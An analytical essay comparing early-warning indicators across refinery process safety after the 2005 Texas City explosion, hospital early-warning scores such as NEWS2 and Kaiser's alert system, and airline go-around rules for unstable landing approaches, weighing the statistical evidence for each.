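On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's managers had treated injury rates, which were low, as a measure of overall safety. In July 2004, refinery staff told a visiting executive that the site's injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever.

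Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls. Process safety means preventing releases, fires and explosions, and the site's indicators for it were getting worse. Leaks were increasing, and the completion rate for process-safety actions fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the site stopped using it to calculate bonuses. The site's safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

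Senior executives knew about many of these problems. The CSB reports that they considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved. BP also set up an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. According to Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. Better indicators would have prevented little unless they also changed how executives decided whether to intervene.

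The tower's earlier start-ups were a more specific warning. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Above that range, the gauge could not show how high the liquid was.

BP had software that should have caught this by comparing readings with operating limits and recording how often, and for how long, a unit ran outside them. Passing a "not to exceed" limit was supposed to trigger an incident report, or a formal review if it happened repeatedly. But nobody had switched on the feature that reported these events to managers or set an upper limit for the level in this tower. Even so, the refinery's managers cited the software in their safety reports to BP's head office.

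Overfilling was common in earlier start-ups, so a trend alarm based on them would not have flagged it. The site needed a fixed limit based on the tower's design.

### The four tiers

The CSB recommended a new standard with leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting, and others for use at individual plants. API published the first edition in 2010 and the current one in August 2021. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from an industry-backed centre for chemical safety, describes the same tiers:

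| Tier | What companies count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A worker dies or misses days of work; officials order an evacuation; a fire does at least $100,000 of damage; a large amount of material escapes within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A worker needs more than first aid; a fire does $2,500 to $100,000 of damage; a smaller amount escapes |
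| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A reading passes a safe operating limit; a relief valve opens; a pipe fails an inspection; a leak is too small for Tier 2 |
| 4 | How well the management system works | Staff complete inspections, training and safety actions on time |

The threshold for a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release depends on how hazardous the material is. Injuries count only if the process contributed to them, so a fall from a ladder is excluded unless, for example, a chemical release caused it. The tiers therefore leave out most of the accidents that made Texas City's injury rate misleading.

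Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to a voluntary annual industry survey. API (2024) classes both tiers as lagging indicators and says the survey does not collect Tier 3 or Tier 4 data. The CSB had asked for nationwide reporting to include leading indicators too. The public figures contain no leading indicators, unless Tier 2 events give warning of Tier 1 events, as CCPS argues.

### How a plant records an excursion

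An excursion is a period in which a reading is outside an operating limit for the process. If nothing escapes, the excursion is a breach of that limit but only a near miss for a release. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) includes in its list of near misses both excursions beyond the points where staff must intervene or shut down the process and milder ones, which are outside the normal range for product quality but still within the safety limits.

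A plant's control system usually detects and logs the crossing. *Risk Analysis using Large Alarm Databases*, by Fan, Seider and colleagues, describes the records at a plant owned by the gas company Air Liquide. Each entry gave the part of the plant, the time, and the alarm's category, state and level. The researchers' software matched the start and end of each alarm to turn the entries into separate events.

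The number of excursions a refinery records depends heavily on its rules for separating events. A temperature that hovers around its limit for an hour may cross it twenty times, which one refinery might record as a single excursion and another as twenty. Refineries also differ in how many limits they set and how close those limits are to normal operation. CCPS has rules for some similar problems. For example, it counts a pressure vessel whose walls are too thin in several places as one event, however many measurements show it.

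API and CCPS both call Tier 3 and 4 indicators too specific to each facility for comparisons across the industry. Each company defines its own, mainly for internal use, although CCPS says that a site may publish them locally. This is a reasonable objection to ranking refineries by their excursions. A public ranking would also give staff a reason to record fewer near misses, which is a separate argument for keeping the counts private. But because definitions vary and reporting is mostly internal, outside researchers have no common data to test whether Tier 3 counts predict Tier 1 events.

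### Whether small events predict large ones

The prediction is hard to test even inside a company, because a rise in near misses can have opposite meanings. CCPS treats a rise as a warning that a more serious event may follow. But it also says that a rise is a good sign when a reporting programme is new, because people are noticing and reporting more, and that serious events may well fall at the same time. Both readings are plausible, but unless a company can tell them apart, any result could seem to confirm that the count is useful.

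Counting excursions that a computer logs avoids part of this problem, because the computer records them whether or not anyone is willing to file a report. A company could also track logged excursions and staff near-miss reports separately. If reports rose while logged excursions stayed level, better reporting would be a more likely explanation than an increase in near misses.

The public data cover only Tier 1 events, the most serious category. AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, lists them for plants with over 90% of the country's refining capacity. Refineries reported 225 in 2011 and 92 in 2022, and the rate per hour worked fell by 56%. Petrochemical plants reported 68 in 2011 and 72 in 2022, but their working hours nearly doubled, so their rate fell by 43%.

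The yearly count of events at refineries fell in two steps, from 225 in 2011 to between 147 and 164 until 2015, and then to between 85 and 116 from 2016 onwards. The industry-wide drop from 164 to 102 in 2016 is nearly four times the standard deviation expected from chance. AFPM warns that year-to-year changes in rare events are not statistically significant, which is right for most single companies but not for this drop.

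A change of definition may explain some of the improvement. AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), a magazine article for chemical engineers, puts the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage at $25,000. The threshold is now $100,000, so a fire that causes $50,000 of damage now counts as Tier 2 instead of Tier 1. The 2021 edition also moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Even if much of the improvement is real, the figures do not show that counting near misses caused it, because there is no comparison group of refineries that did not count them.

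By pooling its data, the US refining industry could test whether refineries with more Tier 3 events also have more Tier 1 events, but hardly any single company has enough data to do so alone. Suppose researchers divided refineries into two halves by their rate of Tier 3 events, and the half with the higher rate really had 50% more Tier 1 events. Refineries now have about one Tier 1 event each per year. If the two halves were otherwise similar, about two years of data from all 95 refineries would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with five refineries would need about 40 years. Pooling would require a common definition of at least a few Tier 3 events, such as relief valves opening.

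Norway's safety regulator runs a yearly survey of offshore risk levels, known as RNNP. The survey compiles events such as gas leaks and losses of well control from across the industry, weights them by their potential to kill, and collects the results of tests on safety equipment. It shows that companies can share data on precursors using common definitions. But offshore disasters are so rare that it is hard to tell, even with national data, whether the weighted total predicts them.

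### Estimating accidents from alarms

Because accidents are rare, Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*, used near misses to estimate the chance of a shutdown or accident. They counted every departure from normal operation that ended safely as a near miss. They tested this on a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The same team reported that the unit produced as many as 5,000 to 10,000 alarms a day (Oktem, Seider and colleagues, 2013).

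The method has four steps:

1. Use the alarm log to find each time a reading left its normal range.
2. Draw a tree of the safety systems that should stop the disturbance, in the order in which they act.
3. Record how far each disturbance got before the reading returned to normal.
4. Estimate how often each system fails, and multiply the estimates to get the chance that all of them fail.

The last step is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the plant's data with a starting estimate, in this case from expert opinion. The less data there is, the more the result depends on that opinion. As a simplified example, suppose experts think a system fails 20% of the time, and their opinion is given the same weight as five observed demands on the system. If the system then fails twice in 116 demands, the estimate drops to 3/121, or 2.5%. If it faces only two demands and works both times, the estimate is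 1/7, or 14%.

The study covered 13 periods, with an average of 142 disturbances in one important variable in each. Multiplying the published averages gives approximate totals for the whole study:

| Safety system | Chance that it fails | Disturbances that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic automatic control | Not estimated as a probability | 1,850 |
| Operators' first response | 7.4% | 137 |
| Operators' second response | 85.1% | 116 |
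| Automatic override | 1.7% | 2 |
| Emergency shutdown | About 20% (implied by the other results) | 0.4 |

Oktem and colleagues estimated that an emergency shutdown would occur in about one period in eight, and an accident in about one in 31. No accident occurred during the study's 13 periods. This is weak evidence for or against the accident estimate, because if it were correct, 13 periods would still pass without an accident about two times in three.

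The accident estimate depends almost entirely on the failure rate of the emergency shutdown system, which would have been called on only about twice in the whole study. If the system failed once in 100 demands instead of once in five, the estimate would change from one accident in 31 periods to one in about 640. Oktem and colleagues acknowledge that this failure rate is uncertain and that more data would help. They also describe the estimates as weekly, which would mean an accident about every seven months from one variable in one unit. A typical US refinery has about one Tier 1 event a year from all its units, so the estimate is probably much too high.

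The method also allows for links between failures. Operators who respond badly to the first alarm may be more likely to respond badly to the second. With these links, the model can use data on one system to inform its estimate for another. This helps when a system is rarely needed, but the estimate then depends on whether the assumed link is right.

The finding about the operators' second response is much more reliable because it comes from more than a hundred disturbances. Once a reading had passed the first alarm zone, operators rarely stopped it from reaching the most critical zone. Oktem and colleagues sensibly conclude that the plant should focus on keeping readings from leaving the first zone. A simple count of the events would have led to the same conclusion.

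Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern at an Air Liquide plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas. From three years of data and 2.7 million alarm records, they counted 70,240 disturbances that stayed in the first zone, 296 that went no further than the second, and 5,113 that reached the most critical. The middle level had far fewer events than the top one, whereas the tiers are usually drawn as a pyramid, with fewer events at each higher level. The plant's alarm settings may partly explain this. Still, a manager who waited for the middle count to rise would have had little warning, since about 95% of the disturbances that left the first zone reached the most critical one.

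A direct test of the method would check whether the estimated risk rose before actual shutdowns. Oktem and colleagues do not report such a test, and two of them founded the company that sells software for this kind of analysis. Fan and colleagues obtained Air Liquide's record of unplanned shutdowns, so the test should be possible with their data.

### Choosing indicators from the path to an accident

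Trevor Kletz, a process-safety expert whom the CSB quotes, objected to using injury rates to measure process safety because most injuries come from simple accidents such as falls. Preventing those accidents does little to stop a tower from overflowing. Years later, according to EHS Today, the CSB's chairman was still complaining that companies watched injury rates while overlooking releases and failed shutdown systems.

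The same objection applies within the tiers, though less strongly. A leaking pump seal and an overfilled tower are both process-safety problems, but fixing seals does not repair the tower's level gauge. A total can also hide an increase in the events that matter most. A refinery that cut its excursions from 500 to 450 a month would appear to have improved even if overfilled start-ups had risen from one to four.

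The usual reply is to start from a specific accident and measure the safeguards, or barriers, that should prevent it. AIChE gives the example of a storage tank that could overflow while a tanker fills it. A controller keeps the level in its normal range, and a separate switch stops the flow if the level gets dangerously high. The site should therefore track the percentage of these devices that pass inspection and the number of overflows and near-overflows caused by a failed device. AIChE notes that such indicators take more work to choose and are hard to compare between sites, but that the generic lists of the tiered approach may miss something critical at a particular plant.

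At Texas City, a list of events to count for the tower could have included start-ups in which the level rose above the gauge's range, failures of the high-level alarm, and releases from the drum that vented to the air. The CSB documented eight serious incidents involving that drum between 1994 and 2004. Six produced a cloud of flammable vapour at or near ground level, and two involved fires, but the refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. These events had much more in common with the 2005 explosion than injuries did, and interpreting them required no statistical model.

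This approach covers only accidents that someone has already thought of. Staff at Texas City had checked off overfilling this tower as not a credible scenario, so they would probably not have chosen any indicators for it. General counts of excursions and relief-valve openings are therefore still worth keeping, since they can reveal a problem that nobody has listed. Past incidents can also suggest scenarios. In February 1994, workers overfilled another tower in the same unit, and vapour escaped through the same drum.

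## Hospital early-warning scores: what controlled trials found

Hospitals have run several large controlled trials of early alarms since the early 2000s. They have enough patients and deaths to do this, whereas refinery disasters are too rare to test whether early indicators prevent them. Patients on ordinary wards often have abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure for hours before a cardiac arrest or an emergency move to intensive care. An early-warning score combines such measurements into one number, and the hospital sets a response for each range of scores.

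### How NEWS2 works

Acute hospitals and ambulance services in England must use a score called NEWS2, according to a review of its effects by Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the rules. A nurse takes six measurements and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from a normal range. For example, a pulse of 51 to 90 beats a minute gets no points, 91 to 110 gets one, 111 to 130 gets two, and anything faster gets three. A patient who is newly confused or not fully alert gets three points. Needing extra oxygen adds two points to the total, which can reach 20.

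The responses come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

| Score | Measure again | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or call for help |
| 3 for any one measurement | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, who review the patient |
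| 5 or 6 | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a move to intensive care or a similar unit |

Scores of 5 and 7 are action levels, although no fixed limit lies above them. They are meant to come before harms such as cardiac arrest and death.

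The next table scores an invented patient who had bowel surgery two days ago and is developing an infection. Points are in brackets.

| | 8 am | Noon | 4 pm | 5 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 21 (2) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen in the blood | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 95% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 118 (0) | 108 (1) | 98 (2) |
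| Pulse | 94 (1) | 96 (1) | 104 (1) | 114 (2) |
| Alertness | Normal (0) | Normal (0) | Normal (0) | Normal (0) |
| Temperature | 37.4°C (0) | 37.9°C (0) | 38.4°C (1) | 38.6°C (1) |
| **Score** | **1** | **4** | **6** | **10** |

Under the rules, the nurse decides at noon whether to call a doctor, sees no need, and measures again four hours later. By 4 pm the score is 6, although no single measurement gets more than two points, and the nurse has to request an urgent assessment. An hour later the patient needs the emergency team. The blood oxygen has risen slightly by then, but only because of the extra oxygen. That treatment adds two points to the score, so the improvement doesn't hide the decline. The score may well have reached 5 soon after noon, so measuring every two hours could have given more lead time.

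NEWS2 has no trend alarm, although the College expects staff to watch how the score changes. Scott and colleagues describe a hospital in Taiwan that added a trend alarm. The hospital's computer alerted staff when a score reached 7 or was higher than each of the previous three. Cardiac arrests fell afterwards, but the study had no control group, and the rule must have raised many false alarms. If a stable patient's score fluctuated randomly, the latest of four readings would be the highest up to a quarter of the time.

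### Two trials that left the call to ward staff

The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, tested a simpler alarm that used no score. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to set up a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Ward staff were to call the team if a patient met any one of a list of criteria, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, or if they were seriously worried about the patient. The hospitals spent four months teaching staff the criteria, and the investigators then compared the two groups for six months.

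Hospitals with the new system called an emergency team nearly three times as often as the other hospitals, at 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1. But their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86 in the other hospitals. If the system had no effect on that rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time.

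One reason is that staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a team prevents a third of the bad outcomes among the patients it sees, but sees only 30% of those at risk, the total falls by 10%. The difference in MERIT was 9%, which is about what such a team would achieve but also well within the range of chance.

Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, thought the most likely explanation for MERIT's result was that the trial was too small. Its planners expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but these were rarer than they had assumed and varied more between hospitals. The investigators later estimated that they had needed more than 100 hospitals. The control hospitals also kept their cardiac arrest teams, which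 Chrysochoou and Gunn suggest may in effect have worked as medical emergency teams. If so, MERIT compared more emergency response with less, and provides little evidence about the effect of having none.

Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly during the trial across both groups of hospitals combined. Without the control hospitals, it would have been easy to credit the new teams with that fall.

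*Effect of a Pediatric Early Warning System on All-Cause Mortality* (Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reported the EPOCH trial of BedsidePEWS, a system for children that combines a severity score with a special record sheet and recommendations on when to call for help. The trial covered 144,539 patients at 21 hospitals in seven countries, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

An editorial on the trial, *Early Warning Systems for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2018), gives death rates of 1.93 per 1,000 discharges with the system and 1.56 without it. After adjustment the difference was 0.01 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.80 fewer deaths to 0.81 more. Since the rate without the system was only 1.56, even this very large trial could not rule out that the system halved deaths or raised them by half. MDedge reports that in hospitals with the system, fewer children reached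 intensive care late. The system therefore seems to have brought some treatment forward, but EPOCH does not show whether this saved lives.

### Kaiser Permanente: an alarm with its own staff

Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care provider, took much of the decision to call for help away from ward staff. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how its system worked in northern California:

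1. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.
2. A specially trained nurse at a remote site reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.
3. The rapid-response nurse, who is on duty for this work and has no regular patients, assesses the patient and contacts the physician.
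4. The physician can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care.
5. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital has carried out the agreed steps.

Ward staff do not see the automated results directly, which spares them most of the alerts.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients whose records would have triggered one at hospitals that did not yet have the system. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients at hospitals with the system had died, compared with 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). That is about three deaths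 avoided per 1,000 ward patients. Patients who never triggered an alert died at about the same rate as before, so the extra attention to others does not seem to have harmed them.

This is strong evidence, but weaker than a randomised trial of the same size, because only the first three hospitals started in random order. Practical considerations decided the order of the rest. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in treatment that could explain the lower death rate and found no consistent ones. They could not rule out that a wider change in the hospitals' culture was responsible.

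### CONCERN: using what nurses already suspect

Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on the patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. The CONCERN system uses these patterns in nurses' records to produce an hourly risk score for the whole care team. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues tested it in a trial published in 2025. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explains that the software treats the patterns as a sign of closer monitoring.

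The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a statistically significant difference. This is four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, close to Kaiser's reduction of three. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, and patients in units using it were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting the system.

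The university's announcement also credits CONCERN with shortening the average stay by more than half a day, which now looks too high. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a corrected result from the trial, in which stays were about 4% shorter, or about five hours for a five-day stay.

### What the 2026 reviews found

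Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of ward monitoring published up to mid-2026. Their main analysis of deaths uses six trials, with 13,716 patients or admissions. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the system:

| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules or scores | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Alerts or displays from predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
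| Continuous monitoring with sensors | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

These intervals are too wide to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. The analysis leaves out Kaiser's study, which was not fully randomised, and CONCERN, which mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. Adding SCREEN, a 2025 trial of electronic sepsis alerts, changed the result for fixed rules to 0.86, but the interval was still wide, at 0.53 to 1.41. The review therefore does not contradict the two favourable studies, and few other trials have been large enough to confirm or refute them.

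The only randomised trial of NEWS or NEWS2, with nearly 70,000 patients in Belgium, found no difference in deaths. A comparison of UK hospitals covering about 13 million patients also found no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.00, but the other hospitals used different scores, so it shows only that NEWS was no better than those scores. Scott and colleagues pooled 11 studies and found 21% lower odds of death where hospitals used NEWS or NEWS2. However, the benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, with no control group, and MERIT shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

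*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a Korean trial that will introduce an AI alert at different times in different places. Some of the paper's authors work for VUNO, a company in Seoul, so the trial's independence will need checking.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good score produces mostly false alerts when the outcome is rare. Kaiser's figures show how this happens. In the records that the company used to build its model, about 29 in every 1,000 hospital stays involved a serious deterioration. The alert catches 49% of these, or about 14. During the study, about 80 in every 1,000 ward patients reached the alert threshold. Putting these figures together gives roughly the following for 1,000 patients:

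| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| No alert | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 80 alerts, or 18%, come before a deterioration. The score wrongly flags just 7% of the patients who stay stable, but they outnumber the others by more than 30 to one. If 300 patients in 1,000 deteriorated, the same score would flag 147 of them and about 48 of the rest, so three-quarters of its alerts would be correct. Even if the score caught all 29 deteriorating patients, nearly seven in ten of its alerts would be wrong if it still flagged 66 stable ones.

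Other systems have similar results. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that staff at Stanford Hospital chose a threshold at which about 20% of alerts were correct and the system caught about 20% of events. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies in which staff had to assess about five patients to find one true case using statistical models, and about seven using traditional points scores.

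In hospital studies, an alert counts as false if the patient does not deteriorate afterward, even if their condition had changed. At Kaiser hospitals that did not yet have the early-warning system, a fifth of the patients who would have triggered an alert died within 30 days, compared with about 4% of those who never reached the threshold. Many of the "false" alerts were for seriously ill patients who did not deteriorate within 12 hours.

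Alarm fatigue is people's tendency to stop responding when most alarms need no action. The Royal College of Physicians reports that in a typical large UK hospital about 20% of sets of observations may score 5 or more. On a ward of 30 patients, each measured four times a day, that rate would produce 24 urgent alerts a day, although many would concern the same few patients. Kaiser's threshold produces about one new alert a day for 35 patients.

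*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, an analysis of one UK hospital, notes that ward staff are well known to screen out alerts, sometimes rightly. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier US study of an automated NEWS alert in which nurses largely ignored the score and clinicians complained of too many alerts. That study covered more than 85,000 patients and found no clear change in deaths or unplanned moves to intensive care. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but hospitals would then miss more of the patients who deteriorate, and Kaiser's system already misses half of them.

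### Who has to act on the alert

Scott and colleagues report that ward staff commonly fail to follow the rules on calling for help, for reasons including fear, hierarchy and a lack of confidence. A nurse who calls a senior doctor at 3 am about a patient who turns out to be fine may hesitate the next time. Airline pilots also often continue unstable landing approaches when their rules require them to break off.

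Kaiser's arrangement removes much of this difficulty because a remote nurse is assigned to make the call and a rapid-response nurse to answer it. The workload is also manageable when hospitals share it. About 44,000 hospital stays reached the threshold in three and a half years, or around 34 a day across 19 hospitals. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals could not afford such a service on their own.

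Two weaker studies also suggest that outcomes improve when help reliably arrives. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, connected monitors on two UK wards directly to the rapid-response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* found fewer deaths after one hospital spent 12 months preparing its staff, rather than the four months spent in MERIT. Its staff called the team 5.6 times as often as staff in MERIT did. Neither study had control hospitals, so other changes could explain the results.

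Two trials fit this explanation less well. Escobar and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kollef and others that sent automated alerts to a rapid-response team. Patients went home sooner but deaths did not fall, though the trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study. CONCERN seems to have reduced deaths mainly by showing a score to the existing care team. This may have worked because the score reflected the worries of nurses already at the bedside, so the nurses had less reason to doubt it and doctors had new information. A display alone is not always enough. Another trial, CoMET, showed risk estimates for only some beds and found no improvement, but its result is hard to interpret because clinicians tended to move sicker patients into the beds with displays.

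Assigning someone to act is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for Kaiser's result. No trial in Yin and colleagues' review directly tested how much it matters to fit an alert into staff's work. To find out, researchers could give every hospital the same alert and randomly assign some to send it to the ward nurse and others to a dedicated responder. Until then, the trials support only the conclusion that an alarm that predicts harm fairly well can save lives, but its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will. Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate alert achieves nothing if clinicians have already noticed the problem, or if nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it.

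### How a ward differs from an industrial process

Most false alerts on a ward take only some of a nurse's time, so a hospital can accept four false alerts for every true one. A reactor operator could not shut down the plant for alerts that were wrong that often, but could make a quick check.

Wards also lack healthy baseline readings for most patients, who are already ill when they arrive. NEWS2 therefore uses the same normal ranges for nearly everyone, with a separate oxygen scale for some patients with long-term breathing problems. A patient whose pulse is usually 55 can reach 88 without scoring a point, but an alarm based on trends in that patient's own readings would probably go off.

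Some patients will also die whatever the staff do, and for them the right response to an alert may be palliative care. Deaths on a ward therefore cannot fall to zero the way breaches at a plant might. A move to intensive care is also not always a bad result. MERIT counted unplanned moves as a harm, but in CONCERN they rose while deaths fell, probably because staff moved patients in time. Counting every precautionary shutdown at a plant as a failure would likewise penalise a good alarm.

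## Unstable landing approaches: a set response that is rarely followed

Airline pilots must abandon a landing and climb away, which they call going around, if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not set up for landing when it descends to a certain height. In about 97% of these cases they land anyway. The rule is much like the one for calling an emergency team in the MERIT trial, but pilots follow it even less often than the ward staff followed theirs.

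### Flight data monitoring

Airliners carry recorders that log speed, height, engine power and other values throughout every flight. In flight data monitoring, the airline copies these records afterwards and runs software that marks deviations from normal values, usually in bands of severity. For example, if an aircraft should pass 500 feet at 140 knots and its landing flaps can withstand 175, the software might mark 150 knots as a minor event, 155 as moderate and 160 as serious, though none of these speeds would damage the flaps. The airline can then chart how often its crews reach each band.

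At many airlines, a small safety team sees the full records, and an agreement with the pilots' union stops other managers from using the records to punish individuals. Some airlines also show pilots their own data. TTR Weekly's *Emirates flies smarter to reduce fuel* (2024) describes a tool that gives every Emirates pilot safety and fuel data on their flights.

A flight recorder captures an event even if the crew fear punishment, whereas operators at Three Mile Island could throw away the result of a failed test. But the recorder may show that an aircraft was 15 knots too fast without showing that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up. Crews are more likely to explain the circumstances if nobody can use the explanation against them.

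Canada's Transportation Safety Board took a similar view after the crash of a First Air Boeing 737. In an extract posted on a pilots' forum (*A new report on a Canadian Boeing 737 accident*), the Board called non-punitive monitoring a proven way to prevent accidents. First Air had no such programme at the time, and Canadian law did not require one. The Board also wanted monitoring programmes to examine why crews continue unstable approaches.

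### The stabilised-approach rule

An approach is stabilised when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and descending at a normal rate, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines check this at fixed heights called gates. In 2000, the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, recommended a gate at 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft is unstable at the gate, or becomes unstable below it, the crew must go around.

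A crew has very little time to respond to an unstable approach. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft reaches the ground 86 seconds after passing 1,000 feet and 43 seconds after passing 500. Because the response is set in advance, the crew doesn't have to debate what to do at the busiest point of the flight.

According to *Stabilised Approach*, an article in the online aviation library SKYbrary, some airlines outside North America use the same gate in all weather. This lets them check compliance from flight data.

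### How often crews comply

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) is the final report of a large study that the Foundation commissioned on the problem. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews continued 95% to 97% of those to a landing. Of every 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 were unstable, and crews abandoned one or two of them.

More recent public figures are patchy. Jetsetter Guide's *Pilots Risk Lives Rather Than Abort Bad Landings* cites Recommendation 24-2, in which an advisory committee to the US aviation regulator stated that about 10% of approaches are unstable and crews abandon only 0.5% of those. A travel site is a weak source, and the committee may have used a broader definition of unstable. OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations staff, reports that the airline association IATA issued a bulletin after unstable approaches rose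 sharply in 2020, continuing an earlier trend. The rise was in effect a trend alarm for the whole industry, but the response was only a bulletin. IATA (2026) still lists runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, among the most common accidents of 2025.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could have prevented 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (about 65%) by the share of those that a go-around could have prevented (83%). The 83% figure is doubtful because elsewhere their report applies it only to runway excursions. They also count go-arounds begun at any moment before the pilots engage reverse thrust on the runway, and assume that all of them would have ended safely.

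Perfect compliance at the gate would therefore prevent far fewer accidents. About 52% of landing excursions followed approaches that were stable until the landing. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* counts an unstable approach as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020, which would be about 17% of all accidents, still a large share for one rule to address.

### Why pilots land anyway

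The study surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. Those who had experienced both were randomly assigned one to describe. Pilots rated how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed on a six-point scale, and those describing a go-around averaged 4.2, compared with 2.4 for those describing a landing. Across the whole survey, 56% of the go-around group recalled someone in the cockpit prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of the landing group. Fatigue and pressure from the company differed little between the groups.

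Blajev and Curtis attribute much of the difference to poorer awareness of risk among pilots who landed. But the study randomized only which event each pilot described, and the events differed. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear (20% against 13%), poor visibility (19% against 10%) and a wet or contaminated runway (12% against 6%). Pilots may therefore have been partly right about which approaches were dangerous. However, many of those who landed regretted the decision.

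Pilots also learn from experience that landing from an unstable approach usually works. If jets have about one accident per million flights, the percentages above imply that roughly one unstable approach in 240,000 contributes to an accident. A pilot who flies 12,000 approaches in a career and continues all 480 unstable ones has about a 1 in 500 chance of such an accident. This estimate is rough because the inputs come from different years, but it shows how little feedback pilots get from accidents.

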